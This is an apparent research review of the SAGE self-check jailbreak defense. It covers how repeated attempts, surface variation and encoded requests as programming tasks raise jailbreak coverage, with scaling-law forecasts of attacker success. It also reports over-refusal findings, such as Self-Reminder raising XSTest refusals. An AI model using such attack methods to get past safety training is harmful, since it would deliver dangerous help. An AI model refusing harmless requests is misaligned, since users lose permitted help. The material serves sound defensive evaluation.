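Ding and colleagues tested SAGE on six open and closed models with seven attacks. They compared it with five other defenses and used two measures of safety. The 99% average comes from these tests.

The result for Gemma 2 was weaker, with an average of 5% of requests getting through across seven attacks. Two attacks account for most of that average. They succeeded 18% and 14% of the time, or on nine and seven of 50 requests. SAGE stopped nearly all requests from the other five.

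Gemma 2 also accounts for a large part of the overall failures. If the 99% figure weights the six models equally, Gemma 2's 5% failure rate contributes about 0.8 percentage points to an overall failure rate of roughly 1%, so the other five models must have failed very rarely. An operator should want the figure for the model they plan to use, especially since Zhang and colleagues point out that SAGE's effectiveness depends on the target because the target does both jobs.

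Ding and colleagues also report that SAGE preserved the models' helpfulness on general benchmarks. These benchmarks can detect a loss of ability, which a long set of extra instructions could cause, but they are much less useful for detecting over-refusal because their questions seldom resemble harmful requests. SAGE's helpfulness tests did not include XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded to sound dangerous.

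Results for another prompt defense show why that omission matters. In *SDGO*, adding Self-Reminder to Llama-3.1-8B left its score on school mathematics at 88% and raised its score for following instructions from 89% to 91%, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6% to 26%. Anyone who looked only at the general benchmarks would have missed the increase in refusals. SAGE might do better because it has the model analyze the request, while a reminder just urges caution. It might also do worse because it has the model search for hidden harm. Its published helpfulness results are not enough to tell which.

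SAGE doesn't call a second model or have the target repeat its answer, so it avoids the largest delays of defenses that do. The model still has to process the added instructions with every request, and any analysis it writes out also takes time.

### Removing and rewording the instructions

Ding and colleagues tested whether SAGE needs both modules by removing each in turn. In a test on Gemma 2, attack success was 0% with the complete version, 84% without one module, and 87% without the other.

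This is stronger evidence about how SAGE works than the comparison with undefended models. Each reduced version still contains safety instructions, so each should have kept much of the benefit if SAGE worked merely by mentioning safety. Instead, the model apparently needed both an analysis to perform and a rule for using the result. That fits the premise that asking a model to judge a request first can help it act on what it recognizes, as long as the instructions also cover how to use the judgment.

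The ablation started from a 0% attack success rate, but SAGE's average on Gemma 2 across all seven attacks was 5%, so the ablation must cover a narrower set of cases in which the complete defense worked perfectly. It shows that both modules were necessary in those cases. It does not explain why two attacks succeeded 18% and 14% of the time against both modules together, and the pattern could differ on a model with stronger safety training.

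Removing a module also shortens the prompt, so the user's request makes up a larger share of it. A stricter test would replace the missing module with unrelated text of the same length, or keep the analysis and attach a response rule that ignores it. If attack success stayed low in either case, that would be evidence against the explanation in terms of judgment and rule. But prompt length alone seems unlikely to have raised attack success from 0% to more than 80%.

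Ding and colleagues also tested rephrased versions of SAGE's instructions. This addresses a common worry that a text-based defense may depend on one lucky wording found by trial and error. An operator who translates the instructions or adapts them to a product needs to know that the defense depends more on the idea than on the exact wording.

In this test, however, only the defense's wording changes, while the attacker's disguised requests stay the same. An attacker keeps the same goal and changes the request until something works, so stable results in this test give little reason to expect the defense to hold up against reworded requests.

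### Hidden states and attention

Ding and colleagues examined the models' hidden states and attention weights to explain why the models can recognize a harmful request but fail to refuse it. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Attention weights control how much each earlier token contributes to the computation for a later one.

Their study of hidden states follows a method from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the method uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the states vary most, then plots each prompt as a point in two dimensions. Zheng and colleagues used the top layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its response from that state.

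In the original study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether safety instructions help a model recognize harm or just make it refuse more, a question that also applies to SAGE. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as one about capturing a person and one about capturing moments with a camera. In eight open models, the two groups were largely separate on the plots without any safety instructions. Adding the instructions didn't noticeably increase the separation, but it moved both groups in a direction associated with refusal.

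The models' behavior matched the plots. Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 cut the share of harmful questions that OpenChat-3.5 complied with from 67% to 12%, but it also raised the share of harmless questions that Llama 2 refused from 4% to 21%. A safety prompt can therefore reduce attack success without making better use of the model's ability to recognize harm. SAGE's ablation suggests that SAGE does more than increase refusals in general, at least in the cases the ablation covers, but a test of over-refusal would be the most direct way to check.

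Such plots are also difficult to read because the grouping can depend on which token's hidden state is plotted. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the state at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them, so harmful requests that it would accept lay near harmless ones.

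A plot made at the last token of the prompt may therefore mostly show whether the model is about to refuse. Any defense that causes refusals should move harmful and harmless requests apart there. If they move apart when an operator adds SAGE, the plot doesn't show whether SAGE improved the model's recognition of harm or strengthened the connection between recognition and refusal. *SDGO*'s training could produce a similar plot in a different way.

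These plots also discard most of the information. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted seven families of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they occupied different regions, some overlapping with harmless requests. They caution that the plots can't establish whether the full hidden states share a common safety direction. Two groups that overlap on a plot may still be separable in one of the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

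Attention weights have a similar limitation. A large weight on a token doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, because later layers can ignore or cancel what the token contributes. If a model with SAGE gives more weight to the harmful words in a request, the instructions may be directing it toward them, but the weights could also change simply because SAGE adds a lot of text for the model to attend to.

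Zhao and colleagues tested for a cause by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. Steering harmless requests toward either harmfulness or refusal made models refuse them. To separate the two effects, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the reply for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Steering toward harmfulness changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left it at "No", even though it made the model refuse the request itself.

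This is good evidence that a model can represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks exploit this divergence. A comparable experiment on SAGE would suppress the harmfulness signal while the instructions are in place. If attacks then succeeded again, it would show that SAGE depends on that signal.

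Studies differ on how much unused recognition there is to exploit. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal directly. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at the same false-alarm rate, internal monitors of this kind did no better than the model's own refusals. Both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 missed between 366 and 568 persuasive harmful requests per model that the models answered.

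The same work examined twelve replies to harmful prompts that Latent Guard had flagged. Matching against a list of refusal phrases had classed all twelve replies as answers. Two were refusals in unusual wording, about half contained hedges, disclaimers or a sanitized version of what the user wanted, and three or four complied outright. Twelve replies are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how scoring can make a model appear to ignore harm it has recognized when it has partly acted on that recognition.

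Together, these experiments make it likely that some models recognize harmful requests in some attacks but still fail to refuse them. SAGE's internal analysis is consistent with the claim that its instructions close this gap, but the ablation supports the claim better because it changes the defense and measures the effect on behavior.

### What the 99% averages over

The 99% figure is an average over test requests, attack methods and models, all of which Ding and colleagues chose, so it isn't the probability that the next attack will fail. The closed models faced only two of the seven attacks, so a high score on one of them doesn't measure how well it resists the other five.

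Averaging over attacks also assumes that the attacker picks a method at random. Real attackers can learn which methods work and keep using them. Against Gemma 2, an attacker who knew the results would choose the attack with the 18% success rate, so that figure describes the risk better than the 5% average in this case. The highest of the seven success rates can be high even when the average is low.

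An attack's failure on all 50 requests for a model isn't enough to confidently rule out a success rate of several percent. An attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would still fail on all 50 about 5% of the time, since 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Combining results across attacks makes the average more precise, but not the estimate for any one attack.

The most important condition is the sampling temperature, which Ding and colleagues set to zero, so the test records only the greedy response to each request. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.6 and that of a harmful answer has 0.4. Greedy decoding begins the refusal every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would begin the harmful answer in two out of five attempts on average. The model might still correct itself later in the response, but a test at temperature zero can't distinguish this request from one where the refusal's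 first token has a probability of 0.99.

Temperature zero is sensible for comparing defenses because it removes most of the random variation between runs. But the 99% figure doesn't cover operators who run SAGE with a tool's default settings, such as Ollama's, even if every user makes only one attempt.

The tests also gave the attacker only one attempt at each disguised request, with no chance to resend it or prepare another version. They therefore measured the share of single attempts that were stopped. Zhang and colleagues later allowed repeated attempts and measured the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

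## What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The per-attempt success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Coverage is the share of test requests that an attacker succeeds on at least once within N attempts. Arithmetic partly determines how far apart the two figures can be.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

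1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, this comes to 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63.4% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

Requests differ in how easy they are to break, so each request r has its own probability p(r). Coverage over R requests is the average of the expression above:

coverage(N) = (1/R) Σ [1 − (1 − p(r))^N]

Averaging the probabilities before applying the formula can overstate coverage. Suppose every request has p = 5%. Coverage at 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Now suppose a tenth of the requests have p = 50% and the rest have p = 0. The average is still 5%, but coverage is 10%. The attacker breaks nearly all of the vulnerable requests within ten attempts and gains almost nothing from the remaining 90 attempts.

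These examples are close to the two extremes. For a given average success rate, coverage is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable and lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does. If all we know is that a defense stops 99% of attempts, an attacker with a hundred independent attempts at each request could succeed on anywhere from 1% to 63.4% of requests.

### Estimating coverage from recorded attempts

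Researchers can't observe p directly. They make M attempts at each request and count the successes, k. From these records they can work out how often a smaller number of attempts, N, would have included at least one success:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all possible selections of N attempts from the M recorded ones, and the numerator counts the selections that contain only failures. With M = 100, k = 4 and N = 10, the share of selections without a success is

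(90 · 89 · 88 · 87) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97) = 0.652

so the estimate for this request is 34.8%. Averaging the estimates for all requests gives coverage. The same records also show how long an attacker would have to wait. If the attempts come in random order, the first success arrives on average at attempt (M + 1)/(k + 1), which is 20.2 in this example.

A simpler method substitutes the observed rate k/M for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the example this gives 33.5%, which is close. The gap between the two methods widens as N approaches M. With one success in 100 attempts, the simpler method gives 63.4% at N = 100, although the attacker succeeded within those 100 attempts.

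Coverage is less stable than the per-attempt rate because a single success is enough to count a request as broken. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their tests of SAGE, the per-attempt rate only fell from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8 out of 100. They computed error bars by resampling the recorded results, which can make coverage look too low because it can remove a request's only success but can't add one to a request that had none. In a simulation with a true coverage of 63.4%, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 4% of the time and otherwise lay below it.

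False alarms by the judge inflate coverage, because they accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of responses, a model that never gives harmful help will still appear to have 39% coverage at 100 attempts. When Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. With the judge at temperature zero, the stricter rule didn't lower the rate at all, so the drop came from randomness in the judge. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable.

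### Ten thousand attempts with surface variation

The best-known test of repeated attempts is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with a new surface variation each time, and stopped at the first harmful response. The attack was black-box and didn't use refusals to choose later variations.

Repeated attempts broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain attempt had worked on 0.6% of requests (one in 159) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand and removed false alarms from the totals. A false alarm could still end a search early, so the totals may be too low for some models. The percentages also include some partial answers, because the researchers counted a response as a success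 if it gave any information relevant to the request.

Many of the successes in 10,000 attempts came early. Coverage at 100 attempts was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of all eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, so an operator who cut every attacker off at that point would have prevented less than half of them. On the Gemini models the share was only 22% to 30%, so a cutoff would have helped more.

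All of these models are now old, and their successors may resist this attack better, but the study's evidence about how repetition works is still useful. Hughes and colleagues compared surface variation with sending the plain request repeatedly. With 500 attempts each, surface variation succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model.

Trying new variations of a request can succeed far more often than repeating the same one. Suppose one variation in twenty always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it a hundred times has a 5% chance of success, because everything depends on that one choice, while an attacker who picks a new variation at random each time has a 99.4% chance. Real variations are less clear-cut, but trying new ones still improves the odds whenever some are more likely to succeed than others.

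Surface variation also makes the attack less dependent on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, resending a plain request gained almost nothing over 500 attempts. With surface variation, the attack lost only 0.7% of its success on Claude 3 Opus when the temperature dropped from 1 to zero, but 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An operator can't rely on setting the temperature to zero to stop an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

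Hughes and colleagues then tested whether the successful prompts worked reliably by resending each one 100 times, unchanged. At temperature 1, the share of harmful responses ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of these prompts had succeeded partly by chance. At temperature 0, each prompt tended to work either nearly always or almost never. This unreliability gives the model limited protection, because the attacker already has the answer from the first success, and a prompt that works 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

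Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in the variations that worked and found none related to the content of the request. They also ranked the requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings for different models usually had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests therefore take more attempts on almost any model, and such differences keep coverage below what the average success rate would imply.

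Combining repetition with another technique further reduced the number of attempts needed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers preceded each request with a long series of example conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Used alone, these examples succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests. Combined with surface variation, they cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of the requests from about 6,000 to 274.

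### Measured coverage on newer and smaller models

Zhang and colleagues tested surface variation on four undefended open models, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. They recorded every attempt instead of stopping at the first success, so their results include both measures.

| Model | Per-attempt success rate | Coverage at 10 attempts | Coverage at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
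| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 23.5% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 49.6% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 54.2% | 92% |

Gemma 2 resisted more than 95% of attempts, but repeated attempts still succeeded at least once on 62% of the requests. A low success rate per attempt therefore did not make these undefended models safe against a persistent attacker. The simple formula, which assumes that all requests are equally vulnerable, would have overstated the danger by putting that share at about 99%.

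Single attempts succeeded most often against Qwen, but attacks succeeded on more requests against Llama-3.3-70B when each request was tried 10 or 100 times. The successes against Qwen must have been more concentrated on a few easy requests. The differences between these two models are small for a test of this size, but other studies have found clearer cases of the ranking reversing with repeated attempts.

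*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) studies GCG, a white-box attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. Researchers usually run the search and then judge one greedy response. Beyer and colleagues instead sampled many responses to 100 HarmBench requests at temperature 0.7. The results after 250 search steps were as follows:

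| Model | Success with 1 response | Success with 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after it starts to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response and less safe with 50. The bottom two rows matter more for choosing a defense. They compare two models specially trained to resist attacks, which look about equally strong with one response. With 50 responses, attacks succeeded on about half of the requests to the version of Llama 2, but on only 11% of those to the model with circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. A low success rate on single attempts may not show how well a defense resists repeated ones.

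Sampling also takes little computation. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one step of the GCG search takes as much as sampling 92 responses. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation therefore does better by searching less and sampling more. Adding samples to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

Repeated attempts can also change how attacks rank, so a developer who tests only single attempts may worry about the wrong one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2025. With one attempt, surface variation did worse than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that makes another model comply, but it had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, surface variation had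 succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

Repeating the plain request raises the success rate more slowly than varying it, though it still works on some models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 100 identical requests to Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1 reached 52% coverage, compared with 69% for paraphrases and 89% for surface variation. Beyer and colleagues reached 46% with 50 plain attempts on the same model and 65% with 1,000. The extra 950 attempts added 19 percentage points, so most of the requests that failed in the first 50 must have had a very low probability of success on each attempt.

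None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to those models, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies. A newer model is safe from repetition only if, for most requests, the chance of success on each attempt is so close to zero that a realistic number of attempts would all fail. Testing each request once can't establish that.

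### Power laws and the Beta model

Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers have looked for a curve that would let them forecast coverage from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

−log(coverage) = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. Suppose, for example, that coverage at 100 attempts is 50% and b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves −log(coverage), because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Coverage rises to about 71% at 1,000 attempts and 84% at 10,000. Under such a law, coverage keeps rising at a slowing rate, and every request would break with enough attempts.

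Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast coverage at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest coverage.

Feng and colleagues derived a similar law from an assumption about how requests differ. They suppose that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α describes the hard end of the range. The smaller it is, the more requests have a success probability close to zero. For large N, coverage is then approximately

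1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 1 and β = 1, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, and about one request in N survives N attempts. With α = 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many attempts to reduce the surviving share tenfold. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so this law and the one that Hughes and colleagues fitted become the same, with b equal to α.

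For forecasts, Feng and colleagues start from the coverage they measured at a small number of attempts n and use only α to extend it:

coverage(N) = 1 − [1 − coverage(n)] · (n/N)^α

If coverage is 60% at 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 is 1 − 0.4 · 0.5, or about 80%.

They tested this on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts per request to forecast coverage at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N for N attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points. It wrongly treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing every time in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of failing every time in 1,000.

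The Beta model can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For surface variation on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted that 466 attempts would be enough for 95% coverage, close to the measured 484. But nine of the twelve forecasts at 1,000 attempts were too low, by as much as six points for surface variation on GPT-4.1-mini. Earlier forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low.

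### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers an explanation for forecasts that come out too low: the exponent isn't constant. Biroli borrows a model from physics, in which a particle needs enough energy to cross a barrier. For a given request and variation, the probability of a harmful response is

p = exp(−s − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. The barrier s belongs to the request and stays the same however the attacker rewrites it. The barrier h changes with each variation, and a higher sampling temperature T makes it easier to cross. With s = 2 and T = 1, a variation with h = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time and a luckier one with h = 1 succeeds 5% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 reduces these probabilities to 0.03% and 1.8%.

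Across requests, s follows a bell curve, and the combined barrier an attacker faces after averaging over variations approximately follows one too. This produces fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution would, so the share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks faster and faster instead of following a fixed power of N.

Biroli tested the prediction with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests on two Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Doubling the number of attempts reduces the unbroken share by only 7% at an exponent of 0.1, but by 75% at an exponent of 2. A straight-line extrapolation from the early part of the curve would therefore badly underestimate the attacker's success rate after many attempts.

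Biroli fitted both models to at most 100 variations per request and compared their forecasts up to 10,000. The barrier model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and about 2 on the larger one. The practical difference can be small, since on the smaller Qwen model the two did equally well up to about 300 attempts, by which point fewer than one request in a thousand should have remained unbroken.

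Biroli's evidence is also limited to five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the language model, rather than changing the characters of the request. A black-box attacker can't add this noise. Biroli reports that the structure of the statistical model also holds for character changes, but tested only these two kinds of variation.

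The main judge was also inaccurate. Human reviewers found that only 14% of the responses it flagged from the smaller Qwen model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge's labels, the barrier model still gave the better forecasts, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than the coverage at any point on it.

### What happens to the hardest requests

Another disagreement concerns what happens after very many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the unbroken share followed a power law for plain requests, but on weaker models it fell exponentially once they added text designed to break the model's safety training. Their formula for the unbroken share after N attempts is proportional to

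N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

They prove that the result depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a fixed chance of getting a harmful response, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In their tests, the added text led to this exponential behavior in Llama-3.2-3B, while a stronger GPT-4.5 model continued to follow a power law.

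Biroli attributes the exponential part to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. After an attacker has broken nearly all the others, that request determines the curve, and the chance that it remains unbroken after N attempts, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential part began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

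The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Text that weakens a model's safety training raises the success probability of even the hardest request, so an exponential fall should begin earlier on the same finite list. Biroli's test doesn't cover attacks that optimize their text, so it can't rule out that such attacks also remove the nearly safe requests. Under both accounts, the hardest requests matter most to a defender, and a benchmark of a few hundred requests contains very few of them.

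*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computing resources they use and proposes a different curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. Several formulas can fit the same early results but predict different success rates for a much larger budget.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with encoded requests under SAGE. Many requests had no success in 100 attempts, so they used a variant of the Beta model that treats some share of requests as unbreakable. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted curve gave a coverage of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured coverage was 67.0%. The curve's forecast for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, still below the coverage measured at 100.

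The researchers attribute the failure to their assumption of a single Beta distribution. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution couldn't represent both groups. They also estimated the parameters differently from Feng and colleagues, whose forecasts start from the measured coverage and so can't miss it in this way. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the variant than against the original method, though nobody has shown that the original works on encoded requests under a self-check. Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion about what happens beyond 100 attempts.

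## Repeated attempts with an encoded request against SAGE

The third premise in the argument for self-checks is that asking for a judgment first still works when a request is encoded. An encoding, such as a cipher or a programming task, hides a request's meaning without changing it, whereas surface variation leaves the request more or less readable.

Surface variation is random, so a hundred attempts produce a hundred different prompts, whereas an encoding can be a fixed rule that produces the same prompt every time. An attacker who repeats a fixed encoding relies on the model to respond differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had usually tested encodings with one attempt per request and had used surface variation when they made many attempts. They combined the two approaches by testing SAGE with an encoded request sent up to a hundred times.

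### Why an encoding can get past safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model has many abilities that its safety training never covered. One example is Base64, which encodes arbitrary data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, probably because they had seen plenty of it in pretraining. Safety training probably included no harmful requests in such an unnatural form, so the models had never learned to refuse them.

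*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, describes the failure more broadly, as safety that doesn't carry over between inputs with the same meaning. Their attacks include translating a request and spreading it over several conversation turns or several images.

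The model also has to be able to read the encoding. Bin Safi often got off-topic answers to romanized Arabic, and such answers are useless to an attacker. A model that gets better at reading unusual forms can therefore become easier to attack, unless its refusals improve at the same pace.

This explanation is fairly encouraging for self-checks, because a model that understands an encoded request well enough to answer it should also be able to judge the request when SAGE's instructions tell it to. The encoding should then lose much of its advantage.

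### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues first released their results in July 2026 and have since revised and retitled the paper. They encoded 100 HarmBench requests as programming tasks, using a method from earlier work. They sent each encoded request 100 times to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with and without SAGE, and did the same with surface variation. Each combination of model, defense and attack produced 10,000 responses. GPT-5 mini judged the responses using HarmBench's scoring instructions.

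The first version of this experiment failed because the hundred attempts at each request were nearly identical. The encoding gave the same prompt every time and the models ran at temperature zero, so the only differences were small ones caused by the software that served the model. Each response looked normal, and the team noticed the problem only when they counted how many different prompts they had sent. They reran everything at temperature 1. In the main results, the median request then got at least 97 different responses out of 100.

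Without a defense, the encoded attack succeeded on 95% to 97% of the requests in the list across the three models, compared with 62% to 92% for surface variation. By this measure, the two attacks look about equally dangerous on Llama and Qwen. The encoded attack was much faster, however. About half of its attempts succeeded, so a typical request took fewer than two attempts, compared with 11 to 25 for surface variation.

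### Results under SAGE

The next table shows the results with SAGE in place. It includes Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers tested in a separate round to see whether the effect was limited to small models.

| Model | One encoded attempt | 100 attempts with surface variation | 100 encoded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.69% | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22% | 0% | 15% |
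| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.16% | 2% | 22% |

The third premise holds reasonably well for a single attempt. SAGE cut the success rate of encoded requests from about half to less than 5%. Averaged over the three smaller models, it stopped 97.8% of single encoded attempts, close to the 99% that Ding and colleagues reported for a different set of attacks and models. An operator who tested SAGE in the usual way, with one attempt per request, would have seen little reason for concern.

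SAGE is nevertheless much weaker against this encoding than against surface variation. On Llama-3.1-8B, 469 of 10,000 encoded attempts succeeded, compared with 3 of 10,000 with surface variation. Both rates are low enough to suggest that the defense works, but over a hundred attempts per request, the encoding succeeds on most of the requests in the list and surface variation on almost none.

On Llama-3.1-8B, going from one attempt to a hundred added 62 percentage points for encoded requests and 3 for surface variation. This comparison is fairer than the ratios Zhang and colleagues report, because it keeps the number of attempts equal. They describe the combined attack as 9, 12 and 75 times as effective as the sum of its two parts on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Those ratios are not very informative, because the combination gets a hundred attempts while one of the parts is a single encoded attempt.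 The largest ratio is also for Gemma, where the attack did worst.

The 95% intervals for the combined attack are 51% to 70% on Llama-3.1-8B, 11% to 27% on Qwen and 5% to 17% on Gemma. The resampling method tends to understate coverage, so only the lower ends are useful, as conservative bounds. All three lower ends are above the highest plausible values for a single encoded attempt (6.2%, 2.9% and 0.4%) and for a hundred attempts with surface variation (8.5%, 3.6% and 3.6%). The margin on Gemma is small, and it looks smaller given the repeat run that broke only 8 requests there. On the other three models, repeat runs changed coverage by at most two requests.

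The headline figures also come from a faulty version of the encoding, in which an error made the programming task internally inconsistent but left the order of the request's words unchanged. After the correction, coverage on Llama-3.1-8B was 61% in one run and 59% in another, which also gave 17% for Qwen, 12% for Gemma and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of these changes may be variation between runs, but about 60% is a safer figure for Llama-3.1-8B than 67%. Counting only actionable successes lowers the original figures much further, to 24%, 8% and 1% on the three smaller models.

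Without a defense, the 70B model was no safer than Llama-3.1-8B, since 61% of single encoded attempts succeeded against it, compared with 50% against the 8B model. With SAGE, far fewer requests succeeded against the 70B model than against the 8B model, but Qwen and Gemma did at least as well as the 70B model with about a tenth of the parameters. A larger model might judge encoded requests better, but four models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences.

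SAGE still compares well with SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases each request five times and takes a vote on the responses. Against encoded requests on Llama-3.1-8B, SemanticSmooth cut the per-attempt success rate from 50% to 33%, but coverage only fell from 95% to 93%. The result on Qwen was similar. On Gemma, coverage fell to 54%, still well above the 15% with SAGE. In the researchers' version of SemanticSmooth, unlike the published one, the internal judge read the request before it was encoded, so the comparison is only rough.

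### Successes cluster on some requests

If all requests were equally vulnerable, a per-attempt success rate of 4.69% would give a coverage of

1 − (1 − 0.0469)¹⁰⁰ = 99%

after a hundred attempts. The same calculation for the other models also gives more than the measured coverage:

| Model | Successes in 10,000 attempts | Coverage if all requests were equally vulnerable | Measured coverage | Median successes per broken request |
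|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 469 | 99% | 67% | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 316 | 96% | 22% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 177 | 83% | 22% | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 20% | 15% | 1 |

The difference is largest on Llama-3.3-70B, where all 316 successes came from 22 of the 100 requests, an average of more than 14 each. Qwen had little more than half as many successes, but they also came from 22 requests.

Gemma's successes look more evenly spread, but 22 are too few to show how much its requests differ.

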